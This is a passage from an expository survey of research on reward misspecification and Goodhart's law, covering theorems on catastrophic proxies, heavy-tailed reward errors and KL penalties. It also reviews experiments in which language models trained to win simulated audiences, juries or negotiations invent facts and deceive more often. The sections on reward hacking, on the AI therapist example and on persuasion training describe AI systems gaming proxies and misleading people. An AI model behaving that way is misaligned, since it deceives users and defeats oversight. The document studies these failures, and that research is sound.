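When people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check if and only if β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. The check must therefore rule out even a single error. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so an error rate of one in a million would already be too high. The check can allow more errors when some states are perfect. If people give m states the top rating of 1 and use at least three different ratings overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about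 m + 1 states. It must overrate a terrible state and underrate every perfect one, because otherwise some optimizer could settle on a perfect state.

In the second result, the world varies continuously, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The check guarantees that, at a randomly sampled state, the probability that g and f differ by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every f, however small α and β are. They build one by adding a very thin spike to f at its worst state, so that g reaches 1 there. They also add a thin dip elsewhere and slightly flatten the extremes. If the spike covers a ten-thousandth of the states, a test of 1,000 random states has a 90% chance of missing it, but a strong optimizer will find it.

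A guarantee for every state would be much better. If g never differed from f by more than α, the state with the highest g would have a true utility of at least 1 − 2α. But sampling can't provide that guarantee, because g could still differ sharply from f in a state that wasn't sampled.

### The worst point on the Pareto frontier

The third result comes closest to the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. True utility and the proxy now depend on the same attributes, and both rise whenever any attribute rises. They differ only in how they weigh the attributes against each other. The feasible set is bounded, and its Pareto frontier consists of the states where raising any attribute requires lowering another.

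**An η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less.**

The state that maximizes the proxy must lie on the frontier, because otherwise the agent could improve its score by raising one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues also show how to construct, for any point on the frontier, an increasing function with its only maximum at that point. The worst possible outcome is therefore the worst point on the frontier. In their restaurant example, a proxy can increase with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction and still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible while leaving satisfaction at its minimum.

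For the school with 25 teaching hours, the frontier contains every way of using all the hours, and true utility on it ranges from 5 to 7.07. A proxy that includes curiosity can therefore leave the parents with 5, the same as a proxy that ignores it. One such proxy is x + y³/100, where x is the level of reading and arithmetic and y is the level of curiosity. It gives so little weight to small amounts of curiosity that it is highest when there is none. In the recommendation system with four attributes, the worst point on the frontier puts the whole budget into one attribute, for a total of 10, which is less than the 14.1 that the system reached with a proxy that ignored two attributes.

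Including every attribute gives some protection. The school can't end up with both levels at zero, because that state isn't on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape. It must contain a state from which every move to another state raises one attribute and lowers another.

They acknowledge that their theorems prove bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. One could assume that simpler functions are more likely, but the estimate would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability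 of catastrophe as large or small as one likes.

Cross and colleagues nevertheless recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. If a quantilizer picked from the best 10% of states and the spike covered a ten-thousandth of all states, it would land on the spike only one time in a thousand.

### How much a wrong weight costs

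A model of household shopping shows how wrong the weights have to be before the loss becomes serious. An agent divides a budget among several goods, spending a share fⱼ on good j. The household's true utility, apart from a constant that depends on prices and the size of the budget, is

w₁ ln f₁ + w₂ ln f₂ + … + wₙ ln fₙ,

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The logarithms mean that each further pound spent on a good adds less than the one before. This is really the world with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 from the earlier sections. There, x and y are the logarithms of the amounts of resource that each attribute uses, and 20 is the total.

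An extra pound spent on good j adds utility in proportion to wⱼ/fⱼ. The best plan makes this ratio equal for all goods, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving money. Both the weights and the shares add up to 1, so the best plan is fⱼ = wⱼ. An agent that works from estimated weights vⱼ will follow the same reasoning and spend vⱼ. The household's loss is the difference between the two results:

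Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ − Σ wⱼ ln vⱼ = Σ wⱼ ln(wⱼ/vⱼ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and estimated weights, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the agent estimates (0.6, 0.39, 0.01). The first two goods contribute −0.09 and −0.08 to the loss, because the agent buys more of them than it should. The third contributes 0.2 × ln 20 = 0.60. The total loss is about 0.43, equivalent to the household losing 35% of its budget. The next table varies the estimate for the third good while keeping the other two in their correct ratio of 5 to 3.

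| Estimated weight of the third good (true weight 0.2) | Loss | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 0.000001 | 2.26 | 90% |

As the estimate shrinks, the loss grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Once the estimate is small, each further division by ten adds about 0.46 to the loss. The loss is infinite only if the weight is exactly zero, which is equivalent to omitting the good. Similarly, in the world with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, maximizing a weighted sum of x and y would drive y down to −10 only if y had about one twenty-thousandth of the total weight instead of half.

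Moderate mistakes cause a small loss. Estimates of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) rank the least valuable good first, yet the loss is only 0.12. In this model, being roughly right about every good is better than being nearly right about most and giving one almost no weight. This result depends on diminishing returns, because with constant returns the agent would buy only the good it ranked highest, and a small error could change which good that was.

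### When the highest-ranked plan is a bad choice

The loss compares the agent's plan with a perfect one, but a household without perfect knowledge may care more about whether it should still choose the plan its estimates rank highest. A simulation of the shopping model tested this with many random households and 1,000 random spending plans. Each estimate was the true value of a good multiplied by a random error. A typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 at error level 1 and about 20 at level 3.

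At level 1, average true utility rose with estimated rank all the way to the top, so choosing the highest-ranked plan was sensible. At level 3, it rose until about the top 50 of the 1,000 plans and then fell sharply, so a household would have done better with a plan at the 95th percentile than with the apparent best. The fall was larger when there were few goods or when the goods had similar true values. An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were could allow for the error and would probably avoid the fall.

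In a related simulation, an agent learned a person's values from their rankings, a method developers often use to train language models. The person cared about five quantities and ranked 20 sample states with small errors. The agent fitted a utility function to the ranking and applied it to 1,000 new states. In about a quarter of the runs, its first choice was among the best 100 states, but in another quarter it was among the worst 200. A random choice would be among the worst 200 only a fifth of the time.

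### Light and heavy tails

The size of the errors decided the outcome in the shopping simulation, but their distribution can matter more. Suppose, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, that each option's proxy score is its true value V plus an error X, and that optimization keeps only the highest-scoring options. An option can score very high because it is excellent or because its error is large. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as the tails of income and stock market return distributions do. The normal distribution has light tails.

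Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a precise version of this.

**Let V and X be independent, let V have a finite mean, and let X be subexponential. If tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1, then the expected value of V, given that V + X ≥ t, tends to the ordinary mean of V as t grows.**

Subexponential is a slightly stronger requirement than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The condition on the ratio means that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. Very strong selection then does no better on average than choosing at random, because it selects for extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although the true value is only average. Cross and colleagues use the word for a proxy that leads to the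 worst state. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail instead shrinks fast enough, as a normal tail does, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as selection strengthens.

The next table compares two proxies for a true value that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One proxy has a normal error, and the other has an error that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Both errors have a variance of 3, so each proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value.

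| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 |

The proxy with the heavy-tailed error is the better guide at a score of 2 but nearly useless at 20, although the correlation over all the options is the same.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether a higher score still means a better option among those that pass the threshold. If the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the correlation between score and true value among the top options drops to zero, and further selection achieves nothing. If the error instead follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation becomes negative. As the threshold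 rises, the expected true value first increases, then falls back to the average. If true value and error both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1.

When a proxy's errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true value. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is only a rough guide, since in one of their examples, where both the true value and the error follow power laws, problems began only at around the top one in four million.

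El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content and asks users whether they want more or less of some quality. Users' answers drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift by a factor of ten. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. The candidate with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any candidate was 56,539. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

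Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually try to limit such effects by subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, because the average score can then be arbitrarily high while the divergence is arbitrarily small.

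Suppose the original model produces answers scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model can raise its average score by about 10 by giving an answer that scores 1,000 once in a hundred times, with a divergence from the original model of about 0.15. It can gain the same by giving an answer that scores a million once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, both strategies would have a divergence of about 10. The theorem shows only that these low-divergence strategies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training will more often increase the score and the divergence together, which may let true value rise too.

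### Errors that depend on the true value

Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are independent of the true value, which is unlikely in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. Let a and b be the variances of the true value and the error, and let c be their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be larger where the true value is lower. If both are normally distributed, the expected true value at a high threshold m is about

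m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This grows with m if the true value varies more than the error, but the formula can become negative if the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point, even though both distributions have light tails.

Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can spoil the result. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where options of middling true value, between −1 and 1, have large normal errors and all other options have none. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling options, so true value stops growing. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling options.)

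In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano and Ishibashi (2026) find the same problem when a language model writes many answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An incorrect answer is as likely as a correct one to score above 2, but about 4,700 times as likely to score above 6. Generating more answers will therefore eventually make the final choice worse.

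Stronger selection on a proxy can also make the expected true value fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where the true value is lower.

### What the tails look like in current reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. If a model gave the highest-scoring example 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic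 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. When they artificially made the scores heavy-tailed and used a KL penalty, true quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. It stayed fairly stable under a different penalty that more heavily penalizes large changes in the probability of any single answer.

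Tails are hard to estimate, and mistakes can also make light tails look heavy. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of scores from a program that detects toxic text. The tails looked very heavy for all four language models, but the scores were probabilities, and many were just below the maximum of 1. The heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input also seemed to change the tail's shape, but the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

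These studies measure the tails of scores, whereas the theorems concern the tails of errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true values. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Ordinary answers may also be a poor guide to what a system finds when it searches for high scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe attacks that search for meaningless text that reward models score abnormally high. Other experiments have found that quality falls under strong optimization even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value.

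*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from the theorems on tails that harm is plausibly the default result of strong optimization, because developers can't show that their errors are the harmless kind or tell in advance at what point harm would begin. The second reason is well founded, since a heavy-tailed proxy can look like the better one until selection becomes strong. But being unable to rule out harmful errors doesn't make them the usual case. The theorems establish which errors lead to which outcomes, but nobody has yet measured how common each kind of error is in the systems developers train.

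## How much information a safe objective must carry

Results such as those of Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous proxies exist, but don't show how often developers would end up with one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study how many bits of information about true utility a proxy must carry before a very capable agent can safely optimize it. They do this without sorting proxies by their errors.

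The result concerns consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome an agent brings about regardless of how it does so. With such an objective, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it. The theorems do not cover training a system to imitate human actions.

### Two baselines for a catastrophe

In the model, an agent chooses a policy (a rule for acting), and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under that policy. True utility lies between −1 and 1. The agent initially knows neither the environment nor true utility, so every value below is an average over the possibilities.

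The contemporary value is the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or what people value. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An untrained coding agent at an electricity company would get almost no changes accepted, and the grid would run as before.

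The primordial value is the best average result of fully optimizing a goal chosen with no such information. The agent pursuing that goal knows its environment thoroughly and steers it towards something arbitrary, so the result may look nothing like the present world. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value isn't negative, and they have in mind cases where it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

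They call a result catastrophic if average true utility falls below a threshold v, which can lie anywhere from the primordial value plus half its standard deviation up to the contemporary value. At the upper end, even a slight average loss would count as a catastrophe.

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same team (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) changes both baselines. They compare the agent's result with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a history of the world that has no connection to human preferences. The size of a catastrophe is the share of the gap in value between these two baselines that the agent destroys, so a robot that knocks over a vase causes only a tiny catastrophe. They call their earlier use of an unrelated goal "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with such a goal would achieve. The theorems below still use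 the earlier definition.

### Theorem 1 and a list of a million outcomes

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that an agent trying to bring it about succeeds, averaged over possible environments. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let q be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound.

**Suppose that true utility is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. If a fully optimizing agent achieves an average true utility of at least v, its proxy carries at least D(v‖q)/p bits about true utility.**

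Here D(v‖q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q, respectively.

In a toy case, 1% of outcomes are good and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The threshold is 0.5, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bound follows in four steps.

1. The proxy ranks all the outcomes, and the agent brings about the highest-ranked one it can.
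2. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Since each has only a one-in-a-million chance, the agent's final choice is spread over at least a million outcomes, and its average utility can't exceed the average of the top million.
3. To reach the threshold, half of the top million must therefore be good. If the designer had conveyed nothing, only 1% of them would be.
4. Raising the chance that one entry is good from 1% to 50% takes D(0.5‖0.01) = 2.33 bits. The outcomes are independent, so information about one entry doesn't help with the next, and the whole list takes 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

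Strictly, q is about 0.06 here because it includes half the standard deviation, so the bound as stated gives 1.08 million bits. The proof allows the higher figure when no outcome has negative utility.

Marklund and colleagues describe the bound as roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the length of the contingency plan. For the coding agent at the electricity company, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But terabytes would be needed to describe an outcome completely enough to distinguish it from all others, whereas the bound requires only enough information to find a good one. In the toy case, that takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long a full description would be. Finding a good outcome would take terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

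### Does generalization rescue the designer?

The bound is large mainly because it treats the values of different outcomes as independent. Knowing that a future with clean rivers and 1,000 parks is good would then not help predict the value of the same future with 1,001 parks, and no rule could describe human values more briefly than a list of the value of every outcome.

Real values seem to have more structure than that. In the recommendation system from the earlier sections, true utility was the sum of four attributes, and this rule ranks every state, attainable or not. If the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions determined everything a person values, 1,000 bits would be enough to specify a perfect proxy. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that learns the weights in a weighted sum by asking people which outcomes they prefer. The number of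 questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables and doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. However, such a rule is safe only if it contains the right variables, so a designer who relies on structure still faces the problem of omitted attributes.

Theorem 2 allows a limited form of generalization, in which outcomes fall into groups that the agent knows in advance. Outcomes in the same group have the same true utility, and the utilities of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest probability with which the agent can bring about some outcome in a given group.

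Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps the designer, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the bound does not change.

The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the records of an electricity grid include 20 coin flips that nobody can predict or influence, and that nobody cares about. There are about a million possible sequences, so no exact record has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. But the agent can keep the lights on whichever sequence occurs, so the group of records in which the lights stay on is always attainable, and the bound falls to 2.33 bits.

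| Attainability within a group of a million outcomes | Chance of reaching the group | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| All are attainable or none are | one in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| Each is attainable independently of the others | 63% | 3.7 bits |
| Exactly one is attainable | 100% | 2.33 bits |

Real records are full of details like the coin flips, so the argument that generalization doesn't help is weak. The bound stays large only if every broad kind of future, including one in which the grid runs much as it does today, has only a tiny chance of being attainable. But Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent already knows which differences between outcomes don't matter, which makes the designer's task easier. Conveying that would take more information, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

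### Could training data supply the bits?

Developers can get some of these bits from the comparisons between answers that they use to train reward models. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts each comparison at about one to two bits, though a plain choice between two answers can carry at most one. The toy case would therefore need at least 2.33 million such choices. If people pick the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, each choice carries at most 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises to about 8.4 million. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) also treats feedback as a channel with limited capacity, in which people first compress their values into judgments and then express those judgments as signals. It identifies the first step as the usual bottleneck.

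The bound counts all the information that goes into the proxy, including both comparisons and whatever a model has learned about human values from ordinary text. The 290 kilobytes in the toy case are about the length of a short novel, while developers train large models on trillions of words. If attainability were one in a trillion, the bound would be 290 gigabytes, still less than the text used to train such models. If it were one in 2¹⁰⁰, the bound would be about 3 × 10³⁰ bits, which no dataset could supply.

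Theorem 1 doesn't establish that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of data, because the amount depends on attainability, which nobody has measured. A dataset large enough to meet the bound wouldn't guarantee safety either, because the bound is only a minimum and much of the text may be irrelevant to the outcomes that matter.

### An agent that asks later

The designer needs a long contingency plan because they fix the proxy before the agent finds out what it can achieve. If the agent first worked out its options and then asked about them, the designer would not have to rank a million outcomes in advance. In the toy case, a few bits might be enough, provided the agent described its options honestly and people could judge them. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual updating as a remedy but leave open when it would work.

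They also assume that the agent knows its environment and optimizes the proxy completely. Developers usually stop training current systems early and then run them with fixed parameters, so the systems don't explicitly optimize an objective while people use them. The paper also leaves to future work whether such systems might behave as if they were optimizing one.

### Goldilocks' law

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that optimizes only partially. The agent starts with the policies that look best in the absence of any information and gives each the same probability. It then chooses new probabilities to maximize

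λ × (expected proxy) − (KL divergence from the starting probabilities),

where λ is the optimization pressure. The solution is the Boltzmann optimizer from the previous section, applied to policies and their expected proxy scores.

**However few bits the designer conveys, there are a proxy and a λ above zero for which average true utility exceeds the contemporary value.**

The only conditions are that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some starting policies can turn out to be better than others. Marklund and colleagues call the result Goldilocks' law because the best optimization pressure is neither too low nor too high.

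In one example, a million policies look alike in advance. Half lead to a true utility of 0.7 and a proxy value of 1. All but one of the rest lead to a true utility of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0. The last policy exploits a flaw in the proxy and leads to a true utility of 0 and a proxy value of 3.

| Optimization pressure λ | Average proxy | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
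| 4 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1.49 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 2.89 | 0.04 |
| no limit | 3 | 0 |

As optimization pressure increases, probability shifts first from the mediocre policies to the good ones, then to the one policy that exploits the flaw in the proxy. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the true value starts to fall.

The proxy in the proof is a small multiple of true utility plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, true utility at first increases at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance in true utility among the starting policies. This rate is positive but can be tiny. With a multiple of 0.1 and two policies worth 0.5 and 0.7, a small λ adds about 0.001λ to true utility.

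The theorem shows that some proxy allows a gain, not that the designer's proxy does. It also doesn't show that a fall follows the gain. The penalty restricts the agent to its starting policies, so increasing λ leads to full optimization only if those policies include the one a full optimizer would choose. They do if every policy looks equally good in advance, which Marklund and colleagues consider common in the problems they have in mind. The usual ways of limiting optimization pressure, a KL penalty and early stopping, also limit how much good the model can do.

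### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

More data won't help if training is based on a misinterpretation of it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth 100 (an adjustable value). When the agent tries to move from the waiting state to the stepping stone, it succeeds 1% of the time. From the stepping stone it can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state.

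The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 1, which is 1% of the reward for the goal. An agent that keeps moving on averages 0.99 on this proxy, because it spends nearly all its time waiting, while an agent that stays on the stepping stone averages 1. An agent that optimizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and the true average falls from 0.97 to −1, the worst possible result.

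Such errors can arise when a system learns from human choices. People often prefer a course of action because of what they expect to follow, but a standard learning method assumes they are judging only what has already happened. If people compare single moves in this example, the method learns a reward of about 97 for the stepping stone and 99 for the goal, relative to 0 for waiting. This is the result with unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind can't correct it.

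An agent trained on a learned reward behaved similarly in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned from transcripts to value the short exercises could repeat them indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

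The company could correct this once it noticed, but another intermediate step might then take its place. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other settings where the best states are hard to revisit and the intermediate ones are easy to revisit but worth little in themselves. They concede that their exact definition of the error probably won't hold in real systems.

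### No path through time

None of these theorems describes a slow decline. In the model behind Theorem 1, the agent chooses a policy once and one outcome follows. That outcome may be a whole history, but the bound depends only on how good and how attainable it is. For example, a grid that fails in the first week and one that deteriorates over a century can have the same true utility.

The later definition of catastrophe does add up utility over time, but it too reduces a history to a single number. In one example on a grid of 48 by 48 squares, each step counts 10% less than the one before. The expected total utility is about 7.8 without the agent and 0 for a history unrelated to people's preferences. A world that drops at once to a utility of 0.5 per step and stays there has a total of 5, as does a world that starts at 1 and loses a ninth of its remaining utility at every step. Both lose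 36% of the gap between 7.8 and 0, although only the second declines gradually.

The order of events is essential in Christiano's story, because people benefit at first and later lose the ability to correct their mistakes. A model of this would have to let people change the proxy partway through, and make changes harder the longer they wait.

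## Language models trained to win simulated customers, voters and readers

Theorems can assume a powerful optimizer, whereas El and Zou (2025) tested real ones in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models to win a simulated audience's approval, which served as the proxy, and counted misleading messages before and after training. Honesty was the main attribute the proxy omitted.

### Three simulated markets

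In the sales market, a model writes a one-paragraph pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product. In the election, it turns a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and on social media it turns a news article into a post meant to attract likes. The instructions always require it to stay faithful to the source. Each market has 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

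Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads two competing messages, comments on them and picks one. El and Zou used these responses to train two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever of its own messages the majority preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments.

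Each trained model then competed against its original version, and GPT-4o judged the messages of both. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive trade practices, speeches for populist language, and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. It also checked speeches and posts for figures that did not appear in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback.

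| Market | Model | Contests won after training | Fault | Messages with the fault before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
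| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | dangerous encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | dangerous encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten faults became more common. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78. The exception was that Llama invented fewer figures in its social media posts after training.

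In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model.

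### Low baselines and a second audience

Many of the large percentage increases are calculated from very few flagged messages. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, and two samples of that size would typically differ by about seven by chance alone. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two of the runs it flagged exactly 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but that model won only 50.1% of its contests, so the increase, if real, brought almost no extra sales.

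The evidence for Qwen on social media is much stronger. The number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, and repeating the judging barely changed either count.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains were mostly larger than with the first audience, but faults increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons, down from 18. On average, invented figures in speeches did not increase, and dangerous encouragement fell by 5.7%. Populist language and misrepresentation rose in every comparison with both audiences. Populism is less clearly a harm than misrepresentation, since El and Zou concede that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

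The second set of experiments also indicates how noisy the measurements are. The original models' instructions don't mention the audience, so their error rates should have been about the same in both sets. Yet the judge found invented figures in 7.8% of the original Llama's posts in one set and 5.9% in the other. Llama's apparent improvement on social media after training may therefore be largely chance as well.

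To check the judge, El and Zou compared its labels with human annotations of 20 examples for each fault. For misrepresentation, the judge missed two of the ten misleading pitches and wrongly flagged none of the ten honest ones. This sample is too small for such rare faults. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of honest pitches, which is roughly the share of all pitches that this judge flagged, would still flag none of ten honest pitches about four times out of five.

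Llama's gain in persuasiveness carried over from the simulated audience to real people. El and Zou asked 38 participants to compare sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. However, they were never told which pitches were accurate, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users with outside knowledge might punish invented claims.

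### Harder training and other rewards

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication, but several experiments from 2026 test the same idea. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its models act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are easier to identify than in an open debate. Another model plays a juror, and the prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

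When the juror was stubborn and started at 10%, 100 training steps raised the smaller model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, and almost every case contained at least one. If honesty is the share of cases argued without invention, it ended close to zero, its lower bound, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts for an attribute omitted from the proxy.

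The same model served as juror and judge of honesty, which is a weakness. It may have undercounted false claims, because training favours claims that this model finds believable. Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, so the models did not need to lie to gain reward, but the reward did not distinguish logical arguments from invented claims. Some of the invented claims were errors rather than deliberate lies, and the models became worse at recognizing their own false claims as training went on.

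Teaching the models to detect false claims did not reliably make them more honest. The best compromise combined advice on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading ones. The penalty adds the omitted attribute, honesty, to the proxy, which is possible here because honesty can be measured against the list of evidence.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit as a buyer or a seller. A judge scored the model's honesty from 0 to 4, and its score fell by 0.35 points after buyer training and by up to 0.72 after seller training. A second judge, from a different company, ranked the experiments almost identically. Some of the harm could be measured without a judge. When a single model trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available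 gains from trade. The training target included each side's own profit but not their joint benefit.

Other results are weaker or mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that, in one of its tests, training for business goals raised the rate of deception only from 21% to 23–25%, and calls this "directional evidence rather than a confirmed replication". In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used real approval to train a reward model that predicts which Reddit comments would get many votes. Six language models then learned to score highly on it, and their truthfulness fell in most runs.

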